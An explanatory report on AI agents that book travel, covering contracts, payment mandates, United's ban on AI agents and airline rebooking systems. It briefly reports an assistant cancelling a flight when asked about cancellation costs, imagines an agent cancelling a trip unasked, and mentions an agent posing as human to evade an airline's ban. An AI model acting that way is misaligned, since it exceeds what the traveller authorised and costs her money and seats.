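# AI Agents That Book Travel: Handing Over to People and Answering for Mistakes

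## Who acts for whom when software books a trip

AI travel agents are programs that search for, buy, change and cancel flights and hotel bookings on instructions a person gives in ordinary language. Some act for the traveller, while others belong to an airline or booking site and deal with its customers. Because their actions cost money and are hard to undo, it matters when a person should take over from the software and who is responsible for mistakes. Both depend on who has a contract with whom and who has the power to change the ticket.

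### One cancelled connection

Suppose a traveller, Ruth, asks an assistant on her phone to book a trip from Denver to Lisbon, and it picks a route with a change of planes in Boston. The company that offers the assistant (the provider) doesn't sell travel itself, so the assistant places the order with an online travel agency, a website that sells flights and rooms from many suppliers. The agency issues an $840 airline ticket and adds a $15 fee. The assistant also books a non-refundable hotel room in Lisbon. Ruth reaches Boston, but at six in the evening the airline cancels the night flight to Lisbon.

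She has a separate agreement with every company involved, and their powers over her trip differ a good deal.

| Party | What Ruth has with it | What it can change that evening |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | The app's terms of service | Nothing directly. Its assistant can only ask the agency or the airline, as Ruth could |
| Online travel agency | Terms of sale for the booking service and its fee | The ticket, within the airline's rules, until the airline takes it over |
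| Airline | The contract of carriage: the airline's terms, which she accepted by buying | Her flights and her ticket |
| Hotel | A contract for the room | The dates of the stay, if someone asks. It has no part in the flight |
| Card issuer | The cardholder agreement | Nothing in the trip. It can reverse a charge after a dispute |

The agency sells under an agreement with the airline. The provider may have a contract with the agency, or it may have none if its assistant uses the agency's public website as a person would.

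Airlines keep two records of a trip, and people outside the trade tend to confuse them. The booking record is an entry in a reservation system with the passenger's name, flights and contact details, filed under a six-character code. The ticket is a separate electronic document with a thirteen-digit number. It shows that someone has paid and entitles the passenger to the flights listed on it. A booking record can hold a seat without a ticket, for instance because the payment failed, and the airline will release that seat after a deadline. On the night of a cancellation, somebody may move Ruth to the morning flight in the booking record without reissuing the ticket, and the check-in desk then cannot board her.

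So an assistant that reports a trip as booked because it has a six-character code may not have finished the job. *Booking.com lance Lola, son assistant IA pour réserver vos voyages* (24matins, 2026) lists booking errors and inaccurate confirmations among the limits that AI agents still have. The contact details in the booking record matter too. If the assistant entered the agency's email address instead of Ruth's, the cancellation notice goes to the agency, and Ruth finds out only when she sees the departure board.

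A fare rule is a condition that the airline attaches to a price, such as whether the ticket is refundable or what a change costs. Fare rules apply when the passenger changes her own plans. When the airline cancels, it normally waives them and moves the passenger without charge. The travel industry calls a change the passenger chooses "voluntary" and one the airline forces on her "involuntary", and a lot of money can depend on which label a change gets.

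The merchant of record is the business that charged the traveller's card and appears on the statement. Here the airline charged $840 and the agency charged $15, so a refund of the fare comes from the airline. Agencies also commonly charge the whole sum themselves, and then the refund has to come through the agency even though the airline cancelled.

Irregular operations is the airline term for running a schedule disrupted by cancellations, delays or diversions. The airline rebooks whole planeloads of passengers, many of them automatically, and often publishes a waiver, a temporary notice that lets agencies change the affected tickets free of charge. It also takes control of tickets itself, so an agency that could have changed Ruth's ticket last week may be unable to tonight. The assistant works through the agency, so it may be unable to change the ticket either. Ruth's best chance of reaching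 Lisbon is probably the airline, whoever sold the ticket, because the airline has the seats.

All of this assumes that one ticket covers both flights. If the assistant had instead saved money by buying Denver to Boston from one airline and Boston to Lisbon from another, the second airline would normally have no duty to rebook her after a late first flight, because it would treat her as a no-show. An assistant told to find the lowest price can create this risk without the traveller noticing.

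### Whose agent it is

The assistant on Ruth's phone is a traveller's agent, which is software that deals with airlines, hotels and booking sites on a traveller's instructions. A company agent is software that an airline or seller runs to serve its own customers. Expedia, the online travel agency, has one that handles booking changes and cancellations within a single conversation, according to PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Takes the Wheel in Travel Planning and Booking*. TripGenie, from the online agency Trip.com, is also a company agent, though it feels like a personal assistant because it plans and books a whole itinerary. To tell the two kinds apart, a traveller needs to know which company runs the software and whether that company also sells the trip, since the chat window is not a reliable guide.

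Some products act for the traveller but share an owner with a travel seller. In October 2026, Booking Holdings, the parent of Booking.com, announced a planned $100 million investment in a new company, Vayo (2026), which runs a personal travel agent of the same name. The agent acts for the traveller and also books at Expedia, a competitor of Booking.com, as Seyfferth (2026) reported in *KI-Agent Vayo bucht Reisen auch beim Booking-Rivalen Expedia*. Because Vayo is a rival of Expedia but shares an owner with Booking.com, a traveller with a complaint could face quite different incentives depending on which of them sold the booking.

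Travel Weekly's *AGENTIC AI TURNS SEARCHES TO SALES*, from autumn 2025, described Assist, a tool from the travel app Hopper that offers customers new options after a disruption and changes their plans by voice or chat. Hopper had just begun to offer Assist to other travel companies too. A customer of one of those companies would be dealing with Hopper's software under that company's name, and for her purposes it would be that firm's company agent.

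A human travel agency is a business that can usually issue and reissue tickets itself, and its staff can phone airline desks that the public cannot reach. In most airline sales it is formally the airline's agent, though customers think of it as theirs. Software cannot hold such a position because it cannot be a party to a contract or owe anyone money, so a company or the traveller has to bear the consequences of what it does.

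The same error could happen in each case. A week before the trip, Ruth asks what it would cost to cancel, and the software cancels the trip instead of answering. Something like this may already have happened. Direct Message News' *A 23-year-old's AI assistant is now seeking a valuation near Lufthansa's* (2026) reported that an assistant called Instinct cancelled a user's flight in the middle of a query. One news site's account is thin evidence, and it doesn't show how common such errors are.

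If the airline's own chatbot made the mistake, staff can often repair it. The airline owes Ruth the flight, controls the booking and should have a record of the conversation, and someone can put her back on the flight while seats remain. If an online agency's chatbot made the mistake, she is a little worse off, because the agency must go back to the airline for the seat and the fare may have risen in the meantime.

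The hard case is an agent that acts for the traveller. It cancelled Ruth's booking after logging in as her or using a connection she had authorised. As far as the airline can tell, she changed her mind, so the fare rules for a voluntary cancellation apply. Her complaint is against the agent's provider, under terms of service she accepted at sign-up, and how far those terms are enforceable depends on local law. Even a willing provider can only give her money, because it has no seats to offer.

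If a clerk at a travel agency had misheard Ruth, the airline's records would show the same cancellation. But the clerk can phone the airline, and airlines and agencies have dealt with each other's errors for decades. Airlines bill agencies for ticketing mistakes through a standard document, the agency debit memo, so they have an established way to recover some of the cost from the agency that made the mistake. Airlines and the providers of AI assistants have no comparable system in general use.

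The same mistake would cost Ruth more on the night in Boston. Suppose the assistant finds the cancellation notice in her inbox and cancels the rest of the trip to claim a refund, just as the airline's system is rebooking her on the morning flight. She loses a seat that would have cost her nothing. She would have to pay that night's price for any replacement, and the room in Lisbon is still non-refundable.

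### What the products can do in late 2026

Google has made purchases available to the largest audience. In AI Mode, the conversational version of its search engine, a traveller in the US can choose a hotel room and pay with Google Pay (Sood, 2026, *Google is turning AI Mode into an all-in-one travel agent*). Google's *3 new ways to plan and book travel in Search* names ten partners, including Marriott, Hilton, Booking.com and Expedia. By November, a button leading to the same checkout had begun to appear in ordinary search listings (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Hotel Search Listings With Continue On Google To Book*). It is unclear whether travellers in the EU will get this checkout (Rijo, 2026, *Google AI Mode completes hotel bookings with 10 partners in US rollout*). For flights, AI Mode instead tracks fares, emails the traveller when they change and shows prices in points or miles.

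When a traveler books through Google, the hotel or booking platform, not Google, is the merchant of record and handles customer service. A guest with a wrong date on her reservation therefore takes it up with Marriott or Expedia. PhocusWire, a travel trade publication, reported that this is the arrangement for now, but that Google indicated it could change as it looks for ways to reduce friction. If Google became the merchant of record, it would have to issue refunds and handle many of the disputes about them.

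Vayo goes further and says it can now book every part of a trip (Vayo, 2026). It places orders through direct connections with suppliers or by operating the supplier's website as a person would. If a supplier refuses bookings by third parties, Vayo sends the traveller to the supplier's own site to pay, according to 商傳媒's *Booking.com母公司推AI訂位功能 連競爭對手商品都能代訂* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. Vayo is still open by invitation only, in the US, and plans to open to the public in the first half of 2027. With permission, it also reads the traveller's mailbox to find existing bookings. If it finds a lower price, its terms allow its system or its human staff to ask the supplier to adjust the rate on the traveller's behalf, according to 商傳媒's *砸億元投資 AI Agent 旅遊巨頭推信箱整合工具搶客* (2026).

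Booking.com also backs Lola, which launched in September. Dent (2026), in *Lola is Booking.com's new AI travel agent*, wrote that it can book concert tickets and restaurants as well as trips. Lola searches, compares and books within one chat, and has free and paid versions.

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), published on 13 November, announced a wallet that lets an agent pay for purchases of any kind, not only travel. It is available first to Pro subscribers in the US. The user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves the purchase with a check such as a fingerprint or face scan. The card network issues a substitute card number for the purchase, so neither the agent nor the business has the real one. Each approval leaves a record of what the user allowed. *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the business keeps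 control of returns and customer service. The cardholder keeps her usual protections for eligible disputes. Whether the wallet can buy a given plane ticket depends on the seller. *The Right and Wrong Way to Use AI Agents* (Stoltz, 2026) reported that some websites block agents by accident and others, including United Airlines, do so on purpose.

The clearest example of an AI agent booking a flight with the airline's cooperation is a demonstration announced on 12 November by the travel technology company Travelport, Mastercard and two smaller firms. The companies said the agent had searched for, booked, paid for and ticketed a real flight. The airline was the merchant of record throughout. The traveller approved a specific booking and amount, and the payment could go ahead only if the transaction matched that approval. FinWave Japan's *Travelportなど4社、AIエージェントが航空券の検索・予約・決済・発券を完了* (2026) noted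 that the companies did not publish the airline's name, the price or a date for a commercial service.

Many products are still designed to stop before payment. In July, Radisson and Motel 6 launched apps inside ChatGPT a day apart, covering more than 1,000 and nearly 1,500 properties respectively. Both send guests to the hotel's own website to complete the reservation. Constantin (2026), in *Hotels are moving into ChatGPT, but not the payment*, linked this to a finding by Accenture, the consultancy that built the Radisson app, that only 9% of people wanted AI to buy for them. Radisson says that booking inside the chat will come later. Such apps can also fail before checkout. In tests for Skift's *The Hidden Hurdle in AI Travel Planning* (2026), ChatGPT at first said it could not use the Booking.com, Expedia and Viator apps, even though the tester had already connected all three. Claude handled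 them with less trouble.

A year earlier, most tools could not handle payment on their own. ChatGPT's agent had the user take over to pay. Perplexity's Comet browser bought a Southwest ticket for a Travel Weekly reporter in October 2025, but it used a card the reporter had already saved with the airline. Payment has since become much easier to delegate, though AI tools still accounted for under 1% of hotel nights booked as of August 2026, according to 商傳媒.

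Where an agent books affects the traveller as much as whether it completes the booking. The consultancy Bain gave three large language models 60 flight requests that named no airline, covering the main markets of three big European carriers. The models went directly to airline websites only about 5% of the time, and they often sent the user to an online travel agency even when the airline itself was the first choice. In a separate booking test, agents that operate a web browser got stuck on date pickers for 10 to 20 minutes at a time. No type of tool reliably reached a payment page, though agencies' sites gave better results than airlines'. Bain ran its booking test before this autumn's launches, and direct connections of the kind Vayo uses avoid the date picker. The tendency to use agencies may well last longer, because Bain attributes it to their cleaner and more structured data. A traveller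 who would have bought from the airline herself can then end up having to deal with an agency she didn't choose when her connection fails.

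## Setting what the agent may do without asking

Ruth's assistant could book her trip to Lisbon because she had connected her accounts and her card to it. The same connections let it cancel the trip or spend her airline miles, which she may never have thought about. The agent's developer has to decide which actions it can take alone and which need her approval. The airline may also want a statement from Ruth herself, or refuse to deal with the agent regardless of what she has allowed.

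### From search to check-in

A sensible default for each action depends on how serious a mistake would be, whether anyone can undo it, and whether the traveller has to speak for herself. The grades below are a judgement, not an industry standard.

| Action | Cost of a mistake | Can someone undo it? | Traveller's own statement? | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Almost nothing | Nothing to undo | No | No confirmation |
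| Hold a seat or fare | Nothing, or a small fee | It lapses by itself | No | Confirm only if there is a fee |
| Buy | The whole fare | Often for a day, then only as the fare rules allow | Her exact name, and sometimes passport details | Confirm, or buy within a mandate |
| Change | A fee plus any difference in fare | Rarely, because the old seat goes back on sale | No | Confirm the exact total |
| Cancel | Up to the whole fare, plus a dearer replacement | Rarely | No | Always confirm |
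| Accept the airline's alternative | No cash, but perhaps the right to a refund | Sometimes, while seats last | No | Confirm, or accept within limits set beforehand |
| Check in | Usually little | Usually, with the airline's help | Yes, about dangerous goods | The traveller does it |

If the airline offers holds, the agent can hold a flight to fix the price while Ruth is in a meeting and ask her afterwards. It should hold only one flight at a time, because airlines' systems check for duplicate bookings under one name and may cancel them.

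Buying a ticket is easier to undo than its price suggests, because a US rule generally gives travellers 24 hours to cancel a ticket bought from the airline at least a week before departure. This only helps if the traveller notices a mistake in time, so the agent should send her the details as soon as it buys the ticket, rather than in a weekly summary.

Cancelling is the most dangerous action in the table, even though it doesn't charge her card. The agent should cancel only after she explicitly says yes to a message that lists the flight, the date and the amount she would get back. It should not treat a question about the cost of cancelling as an instruction to cancel, which may be what happened in the reported Instinct case. If she wants a different flight, the agent should get the new ticket before cancelling the old one.

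The hardest permission to set is whether the agent may accept the airline's alternative flight. When Ruth's Boston flight is cancelled, the airline offers her a seat on the morning departure at no extra charge, but hundreds of other people want it. The agent may lose the seat if it waits for her answer, but accepting at once may commit her to a flight that lands after the wedding she was travelling to, and may end her claim to a refund. Ruth can avoid this problem by deciding in advance which alternatives she would accept.

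### Writing the limits down

A mandate is a recorded statement of what the traveller has authorised the agent to do and spend. "Get me to Lisbon in May for under $900" is a start, but it leaves a lot open. A usable version for Ruth might have these terms:

- One ticket, at no more than $900 including bags, seat and agency fee. The word "one" matters, because an agent that retries after an error message could buy two tickets and keep each of them under the limit.
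- Arrival in Lisbon by 8 p.m. local time on 11 May. A departure date alone isn't enough, since an overnight flight that leaves on the right day lands on the next one.
- Denver and Lisbon airports only, with all flights on a single ticket to protect the connection.
- A fare she can change, and a hotel room with free cancellation. This term would have saved her the price of the room when the airline cancelled in Boston.
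- Expiry at midnight on Friday. Without it the agent might find a matching fare three weeks later, after she has made other plans.

She needs a separate mandate for disruption, because the first one no longer applies once she has a ticket. It could let the agent accept any free flight the airline offers in the same cabin that reaches Lisbon within a day of the original arrival, and forbid it to cancel anything. With that mandate, the agent could have taken the morning seat at one minute past six.

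A language model turns Ruth's sentence into these terms and can misread her, so she should see the terms before they take effect. Ordinary program code should then check each order against them and block any that doesn't fit. If a limit exists only as an instruction to the model, the model can misread that too.

The law of agency similarly distinguishes between precise and loose instructions. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier*, from October 2025, contrasts an order for two seats at a particular concert, up to $400 each, with a standing request to repeat the usual grocery order. The grocery request leaves the agent some discretion, and a dispute would be about how much. Courts had not yet applied these principles to autonomous AI systems at the time.

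### What a signed payment mandate adds

If the mandate is only a row in the provider's database, the seller can't see it and the provider could alter it. With a signed mandate, the traveller's device signs the text with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that she approved it and that nobody has changed it since.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is the most explicit design of this kind. Its Intent Mandate records the user's instructions to the agent, and its Cart Mandate specifies the particular purchase. If Ruth is present, she approves the cart herself. Otherwise the agent can complete the purchase within the limits she signed earlier. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the standard terms include a price limit, a preferred merchant and whether the purchase must be refundable. The signed trail would be evidence in a dispute, and the firm says it lets the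 parties work out where an error arose.

AP2 is a general shopping protocol and fits travel imperfectly. In the version Google first published in September 2025, the Intent Mandate had separate fields for permitted merchants, refundability and expiry, and a free-text description of what the user wanted. It had no field for an airport or an arrival time. Ruth's signature would prove that she wrote "Lisbon by 8 p.m. on 11 May", but software would still have to interpret the phrase and check the ticket against it.

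The Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and the payments company Stripe, limits the card payment instead. The agent passes the seller a token that stands in for the card, and never holds the card number itself. In the protocol's first version, each token had a maximum amount, a single merchant and an expiry time. An agent that tried to buy a $2,400 business-class seat with a $900 token would be unable to pay. ChatGPT Wallet gives a traveller much the same protection by using a substitute card number and requiring approval for each purchase.

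Other schemes help sellers check that an agent is what it appears to be. Visa's Trusted Agent Framework gives agents credentials that the payment companies can verify cryptographically. Mastercard's Agent Tokens tie a particular agent to a particular cardholder and her permissions. Web Bot Auth, from Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, lets known agent platforms sign their requests so that sites can tell them from anonymous bots. Of the three, only Mastercard's scheme also covers what the customer agreed to.

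All of this governs only payment. Cancelling a ticket or accepting a bad alternative flight spends nothing, so no token limit or price cap will stop the agent from doing either. An agent could stay within a signed payment mandate and still wreck the trip. The provider therefore has to write separate limits for changes and cancellations and enforce them itself.

### How often to ask

If the agent asked about everything on the Lisbon trip, Ruth could face questions about the route, fare, seat, bag, agency fee, hotel, room type and insurance. She would probably read the first two closely and tap through the rest, which might include the non-refundable room. Her taps would also become a record that she had agreed, so the extra questions could leave her worse off in a dispute without making her any safer.

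Asking too few questions harms the traveler more visibly. If the agent reads "next Friday" as this Friday, a single question would have caught the mistake. The agent also can't know about preferences she never thought to mention, such as a dislike of a particular airport. Few people seem eager to give up the final decision. Accenture found that 9% wanted AI to buy for them, which suggests that a question before payment will annoy fewer customers than an unexpected purchase.

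For the trip to Lisbon, the agent should probably ask the traveller two questions, one about the flight and one about the hotel. It should wait to ask about the hotel until the airline has issued the ticket. The flight question should show the total price, both airports, the local arrival date, the seller and what she would lose by cancelling, all on one screen. It can also cover the seat and bag.

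Those details should come from the seller's response, not the agent's summary of it. If the agent has misread 12/11 as 11 December when the seller means 12 November, its summary will repeat the mistake and Ruth will unknowingly approve the wrong date. AP2 handles this by having the merchant sign the contents of the cart, so the user approves the merchant's version.

An approval should also expire, because fares change within minutes and approval for $840 doesn't cover $910. The agent can be allowed a small tolerance, say $20, and should ask again if the price rises beyond it. If nobody replies, the agent should not make a purchase or cancel a booking. The mandate should already state whether it may take a free seat during a disruption without waiting for a reply.

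### When the airline says no

An agent needs the airline's permission as well as the traveller's. On 11 November 2026 United Airlines changed its contract of carriage to prohibit using AI agents to "make, modify or service a Ticket" or to buy anything else, as Schlappig (2026) reported in *United Airlines Bans "AI Agents," Claims It's To "Protect Customers"*. Vasile (2026), in *United Bans AI Agents From Booking Flights For Customers*, called it the first such move by a US airline. The definitions in the January 2025 version of United's *Contract of Carriage Document* (United Airlines, 2025) had no entry for AI agents. A traveller whose agent buys her a United ticket now accepts a contract that prohibits using an agent to buy it.

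The definition broadly covers AI assistants and AI-enabled browsers that act wholly or partly on their own, even when the passenger or someone else is watching and approves what they do. A face scan in ChatGPT Wallet or a signed mandate therefore makes no difference. The definition also covers an AI browser that fills in the form while the user watches every field.

The rule is less clear about search. The definition includes software that searches for flights, but the prohibition mentions only tickets and purchases. Dundas (2026), in *United to AI Booking Bots*, took the rule to mean that AI can still find a United flight but can't book or change one. Schlappig thought the wording might also cover tools that look for seats people can buy with miles. United's public statement was about "unauthorized" agents, so the airline could still approve some.

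United also reserved the right to cancel reservations that break the rule, according to *AI Booking Agents Banned by United Airlines* (Cross, 2026). It is less clear how United would detect them, since an agent that orders through an online agency's ordinary connection may look like any other agency customer. But United said it would restrict access through travel agencies and aggregators as well as on its own site, so agencies may have to do some of the detecting. A traveller who relies on going unnoticed could lose her seat at any point before departure.

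One reason United gave was security. In the statement Vasile quoted, the airline warned that sharing account credentials can expose sensitive information and that the tools may cause "unintended purchases, account changes, or use of MileagePlus miles" (MileagePlus is its loyalty scheme). That is a fair objection to an agent that logs in with the customer's password, which gives access to everything in the account. It is weaker against an agent that pays with a limited token and never logs in, and it doesn't explain why a purchase the customer approves herself should be off limits. The other reason was federal safety rules at check-in.

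Critics see United's ban on AI booking agents as a fight over who controls the customer relationship. In remarks that appear in Slashdot's *United Airlines Bans AI Agents From Booking Flights On Behalf of Travelers* (2026), Henry Harteveldt, an aviation analyst at Atmosphere Research Group, said United doesn't want another and perhaps more powerful intermediary on top of Google, price-comparison sites and online agencies. He added that flight searches cost airlines money and that bots make a great many of them. Cross attributed similar reasoning to United's chief executive, Scott Kirby, without quoting him. Aviation Week's *AI* (2026) had already reported in June that a senior United executive thought AI's significance for airline sales depends on who ultimately controls it.

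Both motives are probably real, but the breadth of the ban fits the commercial one better. A rule written just for security would have covered only passwords and unsupervised purchases. United also has some grounds for its commercial worry, since Bain found that language models went straight to airlines' own websites only about 5% of the time.

Delta has reached a similar position without a contract clause, by Cross's account. Its company agent, Delta Concierge, books and changes flights once the customer signs in to her loyalty account. Delta has said that it has no partnership that lets travellers' agents such as ChatGPT or Meta's Muse book directly on its platforms.

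Southwest has a plugin that lets ChatGPT users browse its flights, then sends them to its website to finish the purchase. The gap between Southwest and United is narrower than headlines about an industry split imply, because Southwest is welcoming AI search, which United's ban may also allow. The practical difference arises when a traveller has an AI buy the ticket. Perplexity's browser bought a Southwest ticket for a reporter in 2025, while a United customer who tried the same thing today would be risking her reservation.

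An agent therefore has to check the seller's terms before it offers to buy, and again before each change, since an airline can alter its policy after the traveller has bought a ticket. If the seller refuses agents, the agent should show the flight, explain that Ruth must book it herself, and give her the link. She should learn this while she is still comparing options, because a $40 saving may not be worth much to her if the agent can't help when something goes wrong with the flight. An agent that poses as a human to get round the ban puts her booking at risk, and she would bear the consequences if the airline found out.

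### Can an agent answer the dangerous-goods question?

Airline check-in usually includes a screen about prohibited items, such as explosives or fuel. According to Vasile, United argues that federal rules require passengers to confirm in person that their bags contain none of these items, so an AI agent that checks someone in could break the law. The text of the rule, 49 CFR 175.25, supports only part of this argument.

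The rule requires the airline to "effectively inform passengers" about the hazardous materials they may not bring, according to the text in PocketLaw's *Passenger notification system*. The airline must present this information when passengers buy the ticket or, if that isn't practical, in another way before it issues the boarding pass. It must present the information again at check-in. Passengers who can buy or check in without anyone else's involvement must acknowledge having seen it. FindLaw's *Passenger notification system* covers the remaining duties, which include airport notices with pictures of forbidden items.

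The section asks the passenger to acknowledge that the airline has shown her the information, not to swear to what is in her bag, although an airline may word its own question that way. She doesn't have to be at a counter to do this "in person", since passengers can check in on a phone.

It is less clear whether someone else may tick the box. An earlier version of the rule, published by the government's printing office (GPO, 2014), explicitly allowed it. Remote check-in could not be completed until "the passenger or a person acting on the passenger's behalf" had indicated an understanding of the restrictions. When asked about group and charter bookings, where one person might answer for a whole party, the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), which writes these rules, replied that the rule allowed a person acting for the passenger to acknowledge the restrictions.

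The current text refers only to "a passenger" and no longer mentions anyone acting for her. That favours United's reading but doesn't settle the question, because parents still check in whole families on one phone and airlines' own apps are built for it. Even the old wording would have been awkward to apply to an AI agent. Software is not a person, so a provider would have had to argue that the company behind it was the one acting.

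The rule's purpose is a stronger argument against delegation than its wording. In a 2012 notice the FAA, the US aviation safety regulator, said a primary aim was to raise public awareness of what people may not bring on board. If software ticks the box, Ruth never learns that her spare power bank can't go in a checked suitcase. The airline also has reason to worry, because PHMSA advised, again under the earlier text, that an airline may rely on a third party to notify passengers but remains ultimately responsible for compliance. That advice concerned passengers moved to another carrier after a cancellation, which is when travellers are most likely to want an agent to handle the formalities.

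The rule therefore gives United good grounds for keeping agents away from the acknowledgement at check-in, but little support for banning them from buying tickets. An agent that buys a ticket skips the notice at the point of sale, but the rule allows this as long as the airline shows the passenger the information before it issues a boarding pass.

The designer should have the agent leave that one screen to the traveller. The agent can tell Ruth when check-in opens, have her passport number ready and take her to the airline's own page, where she reads the notice and ticks the box. At United, even filling in the passport number might count as servicing a ticket, so there the agent should only tell her when check-in opens.

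## How airlines rebook passengers after a disruption

After Ruth's airline cancels the night flight from Boston, finding her another seat is one of the last things it does. It first has to decide which flights will still operate, because she can't use a seat on tomorrow's flight unless that flight has an aircraft and a crew. Her assistant sees only a cancellation notice and, minutes or hours later, a new flight in her booking.

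### The order in which an airline recovers

A large airline runs its network from an operations centre, where planners usually repair the schedule in the same order.

Airlines begin with the aircraft, because a plane that doesn't leave Boston tonight can't bring passengers home from Lisbon tomorrow. Planners can delay the flight, find a spare plane, or cancel both the Lisbon flight and its return, which leaves the plane in Boston for its next trip. American Airlines has a tool called HEAT that shifts the times of many flights together when a storm threatens a hub (a large airport where the airline's passengers change planes). It accounts for how full the flights are, which passengers have connections, which gates are free, and what crews and air traffic control allow. American Airlines (2024) reported that it used HEAT 28 times in 2023 and had prevented nearly 1,000 cancellations with it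 since 2022.

Next, the airline assigns crews. The law limits how long pilots and cabin crew may work and sets a minimum rest period, so a three-hour delay can lead to a cancellation even after the weather clears. Crew schedulers call in reserves or fly in crews from other cities, who take seats that stranded travellers could have used. If the schedulers can't find a crew, the planners have to change the aircraft plan.

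The airline then uses reaccommodation software to list everyone on the cancelled flights and everyone who will miss a connection, rank them and look for seats. Airlines seldom publish how they rank passengers, though loyalty status, fare and onward connections commonly count. The software normally tries the airline's own flights first, then those of its partners. Rival airlines come last because the original airline has to pay them, and booking seats with them often requires a member of staff. *American Airlines Widens Divide Between Frequent Flyers and Occasional Passengers* (Morris, 2018) reported that American was discouraging its airport staff from moving stranded economy passengers to competitors, with different instructions for elite members of its loyalty scheme.

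Finally, the airline writes the new flights into the booking record, reissues the ticket to match, notifies the passenger and reroutes her bag. Each step can fail on its own. American Airlines now also checks in some rebooked passengers automatically, according to its *From booking to boarding* (2026).

Because of this order, a new booking can be less secure than it looks. At five past six, the airline may give Ruth a seat on the morning flight, then cancel that flight at eight because the schedulers can't find a crew. Her assistant should keep checking the flight after rebooking her.

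### What staff can do that an outside agent can't

An agent with access to an airline's app can already make many changes for a passenger. American Airlines said in *Team members leverage technology to support customers this summer* (2024) that customers can make roughly 95% of itinerary changes online. Customers who booked through a third party can usually use the app too. But the 95% figure covers changes of every kind, and the things only staff can do matter most when flights are full.

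Airlines often have fewer seats on sale than there are empty seats on the flight, because they hold some back for crew, for passengers with particular needs or for staff to assign at the airport. Someone with the right authority can release a held seat. They can also confirm a passenger on a full flight if the airline expects others not to turn up. Ruth's assistant would see only that the flight had sold out.

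Staff can also mark Ruth's change as involuntary, so she pays no fare difference. An assistant that uses the ordinary "change my flight" page, or an agency connection that doesn't recognise the waiver, may get a price for a voluntary change instead. It should treat any charge for replacing a cancelled flight as a sign that it is making the change the wrong way.

Endorsing a ticket means authorising another airline to carry the passenger and collect payment from the airline that issued the ticket. Airlines can do this only if they have agreed to accept each other's tickets. A clerk could endorse Ruth's ticket to put her on a competitor's flight that evening at no cost to her, while her assistant could only buy a new ticket at that night's price.

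American also has customer service managers in its operations centre. According to American Airlines' *They've got your back* (2024), these managers coordinate help for disrupted customers no matter which airline operates the flight. Unlike an outside agent, they can see schedule repairs as they happen.

### Who controls a ticket that an agency sold

An electronic ticket has a separate coupon for each flight, and a company needs control of a coupon to change it. An agency can normally exchange or refund the unused coupons on a ticket it issued. Once the airline reissues the ticket during a disruption, the airline controls the new ticket, and the agency generally can't change it unless the airline returns control. The agency may still be able to add a flight to the booking record, but not to the ticket.

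When two airlines share a trip, control of the ticket can also move between them. The airline operating a flight usually takes control of that flight's coupon shortly before departure. A reader commenting on View from the Wing's *American Airlines Gives Away Your Seat If They Think You’ll Be Late* described a trip from Paris to Dallas on British Airways and American. After a delay in Paris, British Airways moved the party to a longer route through Charlotte. They reached the gate for their original London flight before boarding began, but staff refused to put them back because British Airways had control of the ticket and had rerouted their bags. The comment is unverified, but the problem it describes is common. Gate staff may have a seat available but be unable to change the ticket.

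If the assistant booked through an agency, it should therefore find out who controls the ticket before it tries to change anything.

### AURA, which moves passengers before they miss a flight

American Airlines launched its Automated ReAccommodation tool, AURA, in 2023. When a passenger's first flight is running late, AURA rebooks them before they miss their connection. The most detailed description comes from a staff memo that the blogger Gary Leff quoted in *Why You Could Lose Your Seat The Next Time You Connect* on View from the Wing.

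AURA identifies passengers who are "certain to misconnect", moves them to later flights and treats their old seats as "discovered inventory", which it can give to other people who need them. The original flight may temporarily look slightly overbooked. A memo from American told staff to check a list of expected missed connections when that happens, and to report any automated rebooking that looks irregular. Each booking record that AURA changes includes a note showing that it did so.

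Airlines have good reason to rebook a passenger as soon as they predict she will miss her connection. She can't join the queue for the next flight while she is in the air, and the remaining seats may be gone by the time she lands. Rebooking her early also frees her old seat for a stranded passenger who needs a confirmed booking before setting off for the airport. But the prediction can be wrong, because the late plane may make up time in the air or the connecting flight may also be late.

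Leff collected several accounts from passengers who lost seats they could have used. *American Airlines May Now Give Away Your Seat* (View from the Wing, 2023) describes a first-class passenger from Portland, Maine, who arrived in Chicago half an hour late. He reached his San Diego flight while it was still boarding, but AURA had already given his seat away. Staff offered him an exit row, and he got back into first class only because another passenger missed the flight.

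In May 2025, a passenger from Traverse City, Michigan, left on time and reached the Chicago gate 20 minutes before boarding began, but no longer had a seat to Dallas. The replacement route through Moline, Illinois, arrived at 5:45 p.m. instead of 11 a.m. American refused compensation, saying a delay had caused the rebooking, then told View from the Wing that it would contact the customer. A commenter pointed to flight-tracking data that showed an expected one-hour arrival delay before departure, which later disappeared. If that is right, AURA rebooked the passenger because of a bad estimate, and nothing restored the original booking when the estimate improved. Leff also wrote that he was hearing fewer such complaints than two years before, though he couldn't tell whether that meant fewer mistakes.

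The best-known complaints came in August 2026 from Marc Thiessen, a Washington Post columnist, and Beverly Hallberg, a media consultant. According to *American Airlines Rebooks Passengers via AI System Without Asking Them*, a second-hand report on the site it-daily, both were turned away at a gate in Chicago. But the consumer advocate Christopher Elliott writes in *Since when does an airline change your itinerary without asking?* (2026) that nobody was turned away, and that Hallberg got her booking back by phoning the airline from the tarmac. His account is more specific and probably more reliable.

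### Whether staff can undo it

The consumer group Travelers United says American will not reverse a reassignment, but the woman in its main example did get on her original flight. Her plane from Hawaii had left 45 minutes late and arrived 25 minutes late. Standby passengers had taken her party's seats, so the gate staff gave her party the last seats on the plane, which were worse. Another passenger wrote in a comment at View from the Wing that he sprinted across Philadelphia airport and got the last four seats to Aruba for his group. A couple behind them found that their seats were gone. The staff told him they had no control over the automatic system.

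Staff may be unable to switch AURA off or cancel its decision, but they can book someone onto a flight that still has a seat, which helps reconcile these accounts. Once the seat has gone to somebody else, staff would have to remove that person to put the first passenger back, and they are understandably reluctant to do so. Hallberg's call from the tarmac worked because she made it early enough. This is a reason for an assistant to check the booking whenever the first flight's estimated arrival changes, and to contact the airline while seats remain.

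American may since have given its staff another way to find seats for passengers AURA moved too soon. *American Airlines Commits To Ending Involuntary Denied Boardings* (Schlappig, 2026) reports an internal order that lets staff offer more money and guarantee rebookings to get volunteers off a full flight. A volunteer would free a seat for someone AURA had moved too soon if American treats that person as bumped, which it didn't do in the Traverse City case. Whether US rules require the airline to pay for denied boarding is a separate legal question.

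### What the 25% figure measures

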